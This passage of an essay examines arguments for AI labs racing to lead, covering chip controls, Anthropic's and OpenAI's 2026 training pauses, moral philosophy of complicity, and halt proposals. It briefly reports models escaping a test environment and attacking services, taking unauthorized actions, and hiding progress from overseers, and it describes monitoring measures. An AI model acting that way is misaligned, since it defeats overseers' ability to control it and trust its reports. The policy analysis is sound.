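FDD (2025), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, answers that China was seeking self-sufficiency in chips before the export controls. It quotes *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015 that called for breakthroughs in general-purpose chips. That plan predates both the 2022 controls and the first Trump administration's restrictions on Chinese companies. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, and by Lu's own account it set off American fears of losing a race.

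These dates refute any claim that American controls or rhetoric created China's ambitions, but they don't show that China would have pursued those ambitions equally hard without the controls. Chinese companies kept buying mostly Nvidia's chips for years after 2015. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to do what the state had long wanted. Chinese chipmakers would have gained market share under a ban even if nobody had tried harder, so their share is weak evidence of extra effort. Beijing's decision to limit H200 imports is better evidence, because it meant giving up good chips.

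That decision might have come eventually anyway. The 2015 plan already linked chips to "national information security", so China was worried about depending on foreign technology before Washington gave it more reason to worry. The controls probably strengthened an existing policy, but nobody can say by how much.

The reply also concerns chips and AI in general. To show that American talk could not help to start a Chinese push for superintelligence, its supporters would need evidence that such a push came before the talk. Neither the 2015 plan nor the goal of leading in AI by 2030 provides it. But there is also little sign so far that American talk has started such a push. Influential Americans believed in a Chinese race and acted on the belief, which is the first half of Merton's sequence. The second half has happened for chips but, as far as anyone can tell, not for superintelligence.

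Controls may slow China down even if they make it more determined. Suppose they leave China with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have, and alarm leads it to double that amount. It would still have only a fifth. Insiders can therefore support the controls while admitting that they provoke China.

Provocation does more harm to the chances of an agreement, because Beijing would agree only if it believed the United States wanted restraint and not a permanent victory. An insider who is sure no agreement is possible will ignore this harm. Amodei can't easily ignore it, since he now says a global pause is unlikely but worth trying for. He could keep asking for chip controls without also hoping for an "eternal 1991".

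## Whether being ahead is used for safety

Safety insiders want careful developers to lead mainly because a lead would give those developers time. The difference premise therefore depends on what they do with that time. If a careful company moves as fast as a careless one would, it matters much less which one leads.

### A lead as time to spend

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by three months for testing and alignment work. If the rival keeps its pace, the developer's lead shrinks to nine months. The developer can delay again, but it can rebuild its lead only by moving faster than the rival or slowing the rival down.

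Being ahead makes the world safer only if the developer knows roughly how far ahead it is, is willing to give up some of its lead, and can use the extra time to improve safety. The size of a lead is hard to estimate. Estimates of how far one DeepSeek model trailed the frontier ranged from about two months to eight. A lead can also shrink before the developer uses it. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a rival 12 months behind gained the same speedup, it would reach the leader's present level in about six months.

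It also matters whether the lead belongs to a company or a country. Suppose the top American companies are two months apart and the United States is eight months ahead of China. If the leading company alone delays by three months, it falls behind an American rival. If all the American companies delay by three months, they keep their order and stay five months ahead of China. No company can use the national lead for safety by itself, which is a good reason to want a law that slows them all down.

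### Anthropic's promise to hold back

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to delay models that could cause a catastrophe. Early in 2026, it added an exception under which it would delay them only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*).

The exception to the promise to stop follows from the argument for leading. If a less careful rival has caught up, a company that stops alone lets the rival go first. By Anthropic's reasoning, that makes things worse, so an unconditional promise to stop would commit the company to doing harm in that situation.

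But people value such promises because they still apply when they are hard to keep. Under the new wording, Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and it has a financial interest in finding that lead too small to use for safety. The commitment also stops applying when competition is closest, which is when Anthropic expects companies to be most tempted to skip precautions. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so unless a few months is a significant lead, the promise may seldom apply.

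A policy with an escape clause can still be useful, because governments can more easily require practices that companies have already adopted. The exception also leaves Anthropic free to slow down when it has no clear lead. Over the following months, it became clearer whether Anthropic or its rivals would do so.

### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be "Critical", a danger level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

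On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

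A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had halted its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also suspended outside hacking tests of those models after three incidents of its own.

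Neither company had a clear lead when it paused, so some restraint is evidently possible in close competition. But the pauses were short, and accidents prompted them.

The companies were soon competing as hard as before. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. By 19 September, a week after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Three days later, Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reported that the two companies had released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other.

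Cheaper models don't necessarily advance the frontier, so a company could release them while slowing its most dangerous work. OpenAI did something like this at the end of September, when it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorization and telling users clearly what it had done. In some tests, it tried to get round restrictions and hide its progress. OpenAI instead offered GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as good at coding and using computers, for a fifth of the price.

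OpenAI gave something up by postponing, but some bank analysts considered the delay good business, since a model that leaked customers' data could lead to lawsuits and lost trust. A careless company that wanted to keep its customers might have done the same. Such delays are therefore weaker evidence for the difference premise than delays a purely commercial company would have refused.

OpenAI later resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and cutting off the models' internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October.

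### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's steps of 30 November are better evidence that a careful company will voluntarily give up time. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei presented them as first steps towards following the law he wanted Congress to pass. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

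Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. Moving staff may matter more than the delay, because a company that postpones a training run without moving staff can use the time to make the next run more powerful.

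Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. But six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A company can therefore give up much of its lead and still gain only a small part of the time it says the world needs.

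Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times took the difference as a sign of how much pressure investors and competitors put on the companies.

How much the wait slows research depends on how much a new model helps. If each model lets researchers work twice as fast as the last one did, they lose about seven days of progress by waiting 14 days for it, and about 45 by waiting 90. The 14-day wait would have more effect if AI began to build its own successors within days, because at most 26 generations a year could then each help build the next, compared with four to six under the 90-day wait. So Anthropic's rule would do little to slow research as people did it in 2026, but it would limit the runaway process that Amodei fears. The rule doesn't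 bind anyone else, and the day before he announced it, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement with a leap in its Gemini models.

### How rivals responded

At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already discussed a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

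Within hours of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The statement argues for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), the limit would rise as safety research advanced, and developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

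Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a week earlier that companies promise not to pass an agreed level of capability until their monitoring reached certain milestones. Such an agreement would let the American companies use their national lead to slow down together. Until they sign one, each still has to worry that the others will overtake it if it slows down.

David Sacks, who used to run White House AI policy, accused Anthropic of trying to use regulation against smaller competitors. He said its model bill would cover any system trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the most advanced models now use about 10²⁷. Amodei had written that the rules Anthropic supports fall wholly or disproportionately on frontier companies. If Sacks describes the bill correctly, its threshold is a hundred times too low to achieve that, and ten times lower than the thresholds in California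 and New York law. His complaint is a good reason to raise the threshold, but it doesn't explain why a company seeking an advantage would delay its own next model.

These responses pose a problem for the difference premise. According to InfoQ, Amodei acknowledged in his essay that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. OpenAI also announced a pause before Anthropic did, and both companies now propose limits on capability. If companies copy one another's safety practices, as Amodei hopes they will in his "race to the top", it matters less which of them leads. He could reply that some company has to adopt each new practice first, but in 2026 that company wasn't always Anthropic.

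### What the time buys

Both companies can point to work they did with the time. OpenAI isolated risky programs more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring, which had covered only the training and internal use it considered most dangerous. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an urgent alert, the company expects them to stop the work. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

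That is a real sacrifice for safety, and a company barely ahead of its rivals might be reluctant to make it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in their paper against racing to AGI, give a less encouraging example. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it reportedly broke the promise and disbanded the team in 2024.

Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make their weights harder to steal. Stronger security helps preserve a lead as well as prevent accidents, because a rival that steals a model catches up at once.

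A few months of engineering can clearly improve security and monitoring, but there is much less evidence that it can solve alignment. In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both men. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and who said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

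Extra time could still help, despite Hubinger's remark, because researchers without a plan may need it more than anyone. But nobody knows whether three months of a 12-month lead would bring them much closer to a plan, and a leader that ran out of time would face the same choice whether or not it had been careful.

### American and Chinese safety practice

Published comparisons of safety practice strongly favour American companies. Chinese developers publish few evaluations, and DeepSeek's models are vulnerable to jailbreaking. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, none of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had disclosed any tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests in those areas far less often than American frontier models.

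Chinese laboratories also often publish the weights of their models. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's safeguards, so even a Chinese company that trained its model to refuse dangerous requests would protect the world less than an American company that kept its weights private.

Moonshot has since tried another approach, removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This is probably a better safeguard for an open-weight model than a trained refusal, because users would have to teach the model what it lacks. It is also evidence that at least one leading Chinese company will give up some capability for safety.

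Publication is an imperfect measure of caution, since a laboratory can test its models without publishing the results. The figures also describe companies that are following others, whereas a leading laboratory would meet new dangers before anyone else had studied them. It might become more careful, or it might not know what to do. Current practice is therefore only a rough guide to how Chinese companies would behave in the lead.

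None of these figures measures how well a developer controls its own AI. The American record on that is mixed because of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies disclosed what had happened and changed their practices, as a careful developer should. Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese laboratories have had fewer such incidents or only reported fewer.

### The case against racing

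Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries that race to AGI greatly increase the risk of catastrophe and gain less than they expect. They use "racing" to mean acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A country that races avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors.

They describe five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. AI with the wrong goals could seize power, or a small group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. A country that feared domination could start a war to stop its rival from building AGI. A series of disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed, or people could gradually hand over power to AI because competition rewarded those who did. Solving alignment removes only the first danger, so a leader that spent its whole lead on alignment would leave the other four unaddressed.

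Addressing those other dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take years to build. Faster AI can help a little, for example by improving political debate, but it can't make a parliament deliberate or rivals trust each other on demand. Society as a whole therefore needs the time, not just one company's researchers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests that show when a model is too dangerous to train further or release. They borrow a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as an AI's capability stays below the level its developer can handle. Tests can show the developer when it is about to exceed that level, but this is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

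Racing also reduces the time for safety research more directly. If it doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before a stronger one arrives. Supporters of racing answer that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, and that such models can help with the research. This is a reason to build the next model, but once it exists, researchers still learn more from it in a year than in six months. More AI labour could make up for the lost time, but companies in a race have reason to use that labour to make their models more capable instead.

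Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let a country dominate the world. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Leads that large may be hard to get, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier and followers can copy or steal the leader's models. People generally place AI companies at two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A country that saw itself losing badly might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

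A very rapid burst of self-improvement could produce a large lead anyway. But it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a government that can't control its AI wouldn't benefit from the lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two alternatives to racing. Under the deterrence scheme proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, countries would hold back from superintelligence because rivals threatened to disable any project that tried to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but would not last, since better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. It could also lead to nuclear war if one side misjudged what the other was building. The two prefer cooperation, including joint safety research and shared rules for testing, but admit they haven't assessed how likely countries are to cooperate enough.

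### A clear lead or a close race

Anthropic answers that a close race is the most dangerous situation, because it discourages companies from taking precautions and governments from regulating. In September, for example, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". A government that thinks this way is unlikely to make its companies give up even a small lead for the sake of safety.

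The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because they make different comparisons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare racing with mutual restraint, while Anthropic compares a close race with a clear lead. Mutual restraint could be the safest outcome, followed by a clear lead and then a close race. If so, Anthropic's comparison is relevant only if mutual restraint isn't possible.

How a country gets its lead also matters. If it trains new models as fast as it can, it gives up time for safety work now in the hope of having more later, and it may never feel able to stop. Chip controls and better security don't require giving up that time. Amodei's November plan relies mostly on them, so it only partly fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing. But the plan still involves trying to slow China down, which could provoke the hostility they warn about.

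Bessent's reaction also suggests that insiders make the American lead harder to use for safety when they persuade governments to protect it by stressing how terrible losing it would be. If falling even slightly behind would be a disaster, the United States has to keep a large margin and can give up very little of its lead for safety. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a small lead doesn't bring dominance, a much smaller margin would probably be enough.

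## Whether an unavoidable race creates a duty to lead

Even if the insiders are right that the race will go on at the same speed whatever they do, joining it could still be wrong, or it could be permissible but not required. Philosophers debated both questions in the 1970s, with chemical weapons as their main example.

### George's job

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes a chemist called George, who has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will probably pursue the research more keenly.

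A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm that follow from them, says George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly.

Williams objects to the utilitarian's reasoning about George, whether or not George should refuse. He pairs George with Jim, a traveller who finds a captain about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain will free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams supposed that the utilitarian was right about Jim but still objected to the reasoning. The calculation makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself, and it treats his deepest convictions as one more item to add up. Williams wrote that it turns a person into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects,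 including his own", and whatever decision produces the best total.

An AI researcher who fears superintelligence could say the same about a job offer from a frontier company. Williams gives her a reason to deny that her rivals' plans can oblige her to help build superintelligence. He doesn't prove that she must refuse, so his objection is stronger against a duty to lead than against a permission to take part.

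The 2021 survey *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* applied Williams's argument to AI developers, but Joe Carlsmith's hesitant defence of Anthropic is closer to the utilitarian approach of weighing good effects against bad ones.

George's choice is more like an engineer's decision to take a job than a company's decision to join the race. There is only one vacancy, so by filling it he keeps out a keener chemist. A company that joins a race keeps nobody out. OpenAI, for example, carried on after Anthropic's founders left. George also does good by being less zealous than his rival, whereas a company that wants to lead must be at least as good as its rivals at building the technology it fears. The company can still make the world safer by handling that technology more carefully, but this is a different argument from the one for George taking the job.

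### Stealing beans

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined George's kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought it justified too much. Somebody will always apply to be a hired killer or a police torturer, so if "someone else will do it" excuses the weapons scientist, it seems to excuse the killer and the torturer too. But Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he couldn't simply dismiss the excuse.

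Glover distinguished the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. To attack the first, he imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The next week they have qualms about doing it again. Each lunch is a bowl of 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but every bandit can say that he harmed nobody noticeably. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a real harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, which in this case is one whole lunch per bandit.

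An engineer who helps build a dangerous model is not excused because her code is a tiny part of it. If 1,000 engineers together make the model arrive 1,000 days sooner, her share of the harm is that the whole world has one day less to prepare.

Safety insiders usually make the second claim, which the bean example doesn't refute. If another bandit would replace any who stays home, the villagers lose the same number of beans either way. Glover answered this excuse by looking for side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work might do something useful instead, while the person who takes the job might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle can also make the work a little less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can may find that dishonesty spreads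 to the rest of his life.

How much side effects matter depends on who takes the job. Glover admitted they might not outweigh the reasons for taking it if the scientist had a large family, no influence and hardly any chance of other work. They would matter far more for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. Most AI engineers are closer to the first case, while Amodei is closer to Russell. Williams thought it implausible that George would set a precedent, because his position wasn't public enough. But a well-known company that warns of catastrophe and keeps building may well set one. Even if the race's speed is fixed, the company's example can affect how carefully others build AI and what laws the public will support. Amodei thinks Anthropic's example has made the industry safer, so side effects could also count in favour of joining.

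For countries, Glover's paper offers some support to each side. One of his examples of the excuse is the defense of British arms sales to apartheid South Africa, which was that another country would sell the weapons instead. But he also rejects the usual retort, "what if everyone did that?" A state with armed rivals could disarm because of that question and be destroyed because nobody else disarmed. So the fact that universal restraint would be best doesn't show that the United States should hold back alone.

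### What people do together

Derek Parfit took up Glover's problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button once. Each press makes the pain of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit held that each torturer acts just as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone.

Parfit applied similar reasoning to acts that make no difference. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argued that each acted wrongly because together they killed the man.

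When each of three AI companies would build a dangerous system even if the other two stopped, each can correctly say that stopping on its own would achieve nothing. On Parfit's 1984 account, this is no better a defence than that of two gunmen who shoot the same person at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed.

A careful company can cite another of Parfit's cases. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y ought to do it. The victim loses nothing that matters, another person lives, and X is the real murderer.

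The difference lies in who belongs to the group that does the harm. For Parfit, it is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. X could have prevented it alone, because Y would not have killed the man if X hadn't poisoned him. A careful company is therefore like Y only if it would not build superintelligence if it had no careless rivals. If it would go ahead anyway, for the profits or for the benefits of AI, it is like one of the gunmen. Amodei's statement that Anthropic should join a verifiable global pause suggests that the company is like Y, but his view that a pause would be undesirable partly because AI has great benefits suggests the opposite.

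Parfit later withdrew part of this in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft. He wrote that he had been wrong to infer that when people act wrongly together, each of them acts wrongly. Each may be doing the best he can, given what the others do, even though together they could have done better. In practice, what a person ought to do depends on what he has reason to expect the others to do. So a country with good reason to be certain that its rival will race may be right to race too, even if the two are jointly producing a disaster.

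This is the more comfortable view for a safety insider, but an insider who accepts it still has a duty. Parfit thought that when people can aim for the better outcome without sacrifice, they should do so if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. A country that stopped alone might lose a great deal. It would risk much less by offering to stop if its rival does, and governments can make that offer more credibly than companies can. Parfit had also held, in 1984, that someone who has done the best act available to him alone should ask whether he could have persuaded his group to do better. An insider who builds without ever trying to persuade the others to stop would fail that test.

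One engineer has little power over any of this, but Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are enormous. A nuclear engineer should not neglect a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If an AI engineer's work changes the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it changes the expected number of deaths by about eight. The size of the change is the same whether she raises or lowers the risk, and she may not know which she is doing.

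### From permission to duty

A strict consequentialist thinks the best available act is always required, so any permission to lead is also a duty to lead. If leading is the best thing a careful company can do, it must lead. But the company then has to compare leading with everything else its people could do.

With the invented numbers of the earlier break-even example, a careful company that took part in a completely exogenous race removed 3 percentage points of risk. Suppose there is only an even chance that it stays careful once it is ahead, and that otherwise it behaves like its rivals. It then removes 1.5 points. If the same people could remove 2 points by working for regulators or on a treaty, a consequentialist has to tell them to leave. In general, they have a duty to lead only if

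*p* × *s* × (*c* − *r*) > *a*,

where *p* is the gain in the chance that a careful company leads, *s* is the chance that it stays careful, *c* and *r* are the risks under a careless and a careful leader, and *a* is the risk that its people could remove by doing something else. Knowing that the race is unavoidable settles none of these numbers.

The duty would also not fall on every careful company. Parfit describes a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. If four others are ready to do it, a fifth person who could save ten lives elsewhere should save those ten instead. A second careful company may be in the fifth person's position. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI, and to help it instead, makes good sense on this view.

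Non-consequentialists often think that choosing a lesser evil can be permissible without being required. Jim's case is the best evidence that it is sometimes required. Nineteen people will certainly live if he shoots, and the villagers, including the men against the wall, are begging him to accept. An AI company has no such certainty. The people it puts at risk have not asked it to lead, and many might prefer that it campaign for a halt. Leading could still be right, but it is much harder to say that someone who refuses has wronged anybody.

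These doubts do not undermine a weaker duty. Parfit (1979), in *Correspondence*, discusses rescues so dangerous that nobody has to attempt them. Someone who attempts such a rescue can still be criticized for saving one person when he could have saved five at the same risk. By the same reasoning, perhaps nobody has to build superintelligence, but anyone who does must take as much care as possible. This duty applies only to people already in the race. It does not require anyone else to enter, and insiders can accept it without condemning an engineer who resigns.

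A company that couldn't lead would also have no duty to lead, since moral philosophers commonly hold that people can have a duty to do only what they can do. A company far behind the frontier might have a duty to try to catch up, but only if it had a reasonable chance and no better use for the money. Being able to lead but not to stay careful is a worse problem, because competition may weaken a company's standards just as it reaches the front. The company can't base a duty to lead on its present good intentions if it has reason to expect that it will abandon them. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that companies can stay careful under pressure for weeks, but not yet that they can do so for years.

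Profit does not cancel a duty. A paid lifeguard must still rescue swimmers, and the utilitarian counts George's salary as a point in favour of the job. If anything, a company that profits from leading can hardly object that a duty to lead is too demanding. But a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong motive to believe that the race is unavoidable and that it is safer than its rivals, so its claims on both points deserve less trust. Its conduct when safety costs it money is better evidence, which makes Anthropic's six-week training delay more informative than its essays.

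A government is in a different position because it acts on behalf of other people. Williams treated politics separately. *Politics and Moral Character* discusses politicians who do "morally disagreeable" things and what sort of people they need to be. A president who avoided doing such things by letting a hostile power dominate her citizens would fail them in a way that George would not fail anyone by staying unemployed. This makes a duty to lead more plausible for a country than for a company or an engineer. But the president's duty, like that of China's president, is to protect her own country's citizens, and leading fulfils it only if it makes them safer.

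### When everyone is the responsible one

Altman wanted to get ahead of Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted Altman, Amodei fears a Chinese lead, and Liu Shengyu at DeepSeek fears an Anthropic lead. All of them may be sincere. If the responsible actor ought to lead, each will think that means them and conclude that they should race.

The philosopher Richard Hare held that moral judgements must be universalisable, meaning that anyone who says "I ought to do this" must be willing to say the same of anybody in a similar position. If believing oneself to be the careful one is enough to create a duty to race, Amodei has to accept that DeepSeek's founder, if he believes this of himself, ought to race too.

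Defenders can answer that the duty applies only to companies that really are responsible, not to every company that believes it is. That is correct in principle, but companies have to act on what they believe. If five companies each think they are the most careful, at most one is right. A company with no better evidence than the other four should suspect that it is about average, and the world gains nothing when one average company overtakes another. If all five accept the argument anyway, they also create the race that each treats as unavoidable.

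Glover considered a related objection, that it would be disastrous if everybody judged each act by its consequences, because most people reason carelessly and in their own favour. One of his replies was that a morality can be correct even if it requires its followers to keep parts of it secret. AI companies can't use that reply, because they have published their argument where their rivals can read it.

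The duty to lead is better limited to companies that meet standards set and checked by outsiders. Neither the company nor its rivals can be the judge, and its own government may care more about beating China than about safety. The most suitable judge would be a regulator or a group of independent evaluators, with the same access as employees, funding from outside the company, and the freedom to publish a failing verdict. They would need to look at conduct as well as policies, for example whether the company delayed a model that failed its tests.

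The judges would also need a minimum standard, not just a ranking. A company that runs a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is better than one that runs a 20 per cent risk, but it is hard to believe that anyone has a duty to impose a 10 per cent risk on everyone else.

With such a judge, rival companies could no longer all appoint themselves leader. Judging countries is harder, because neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the other's verdict on which of them was fit to lead. Only an international inspectorate could plausibly do the job, and it would need access to both countries' laboratories and data centres. It would not need the power to stop anyone, so a defender of the argument could think the inspectorate would work and still doubt that a halt could be enforced. But inspectors who could tell whether China was developing AI carefully could probably also tell whether it had stopped,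 so the defender would have to give up one of the main reasons for thinking a halt impossible, which is that nobody could verify it.

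## The reply that the race is chosen

Halt advocates think nobody is fit to build superintelligence, so they would not ask an inspectorate to decide who should lead. They share the insiders' fear of the race, but argue that it continues because people choose to run it, and that those people could stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was worrying about alignment years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In their 2025 book, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die, including the builders. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark had made a similar point against Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies. He wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he called the race to AGI a "suicide race", which both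 sides lose if either finishes.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their work, offered a different analogy in Time in 2023. A crowd is standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks Bob might sprint, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. The safety insiders reason the same way as this person, who may break the ice even if he is right about Bob.

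Together these writers make a strong case. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a careful leader is barely safer than a careless one. A few companies do nearly all the frontier work, and two governments have power over nearly all of them. Each company says it must continue because the others will. If they mean it, an agreement that stopped them all would give each what it says it wants.

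### Three claims in one

The statement that the race is chosen can mean that every participant chooses to take part. That is hard to deny of Anthropic, because nobody forces a company to raise money for technology that it says could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave investors this warning before it sold shares to the public.

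Everyone in a race can have chosen to enter it even if no single participant can stop it, just as everyone in a traffic jam chose to drive. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because he believes superintelligence would come without him. He may be right about that even though taking part is his choice, so the reply does not refute the continuation premise. It weakens the low-cost premise more, because a company that chose to enter is responsible for any haste it added.

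A different claim is that governments could agree to stop, which contradicts the no-halt premise. *The Problem* (2025), by Rob Bensinger and his colleagues at MIRI, argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe. MIRI nevertheless agrees with the insiders that if one country stopped alone, others would catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that even an agreement between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

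Halt advocates also say that the race exists only because people believe there is a prize. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that there is no economic pressure to build a machine that would ruin its maker. If leaders in Washington and Beijing expected superintelligence to kill them, they would have no reason to race. The continuation premise would then fail because rivals would stop, and the difference premise would fail because a careful leader would die along with everyone else.

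But "only" is too strong. Companies earn billions from AI that is nowhere near superintelligence, and each improvement helps to pay for the next. They could end up building dangerous AI without believing in any final prize. Grace allows for this when she writes that people might build a ruinous machine by mistake, or because they would enjoy the gains before the harm arrived.

Tegmark's answer is to keep the profitable part of AI. He wants governments to permit "tool AI", meaning useful systems that people can control, and to require companies to prove that control before they build anything stronger. He thinks each government has selfish reasons to impose such rules at home, since it doesn't want its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. An advantage of this plan is that it can begin without a treaty. Its weakness is that the line between tool AI and stronger systems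 is hard to draw, because companies are using the same coding agents that write payroll programs to speed up the development of their next models.

### When winning is fatal

The game between two countries changes as superintelligence becomes more lethal. Suppose each country values extinction at 0, a world without superintelligence at 1, surviving after winning the race at 2, and surviving after losing at 0.5. Superintelligence kills everyone with probability *d*, whoever builds it. A country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

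If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 1 and racing is worth 2(1 − *d*). If the rival races, holding back is worth 0.5(1 − *d*) and racing is worth 1.25(1 − *d*).

| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Holding back is better when the rival's chance of racing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | hold 1, race 1.8 | hold 0.45, race 1.13 | never low enough |
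| 60% | hold 1, race 0.8 | hold 0.2, race 0.5 | below 40% |
| 95% | hold 1, race 0.1 | hold 0.03, race 0.06 | below 96% |
| 100% | hold 1, race 0 | hold 0, race 0 | below 100% |

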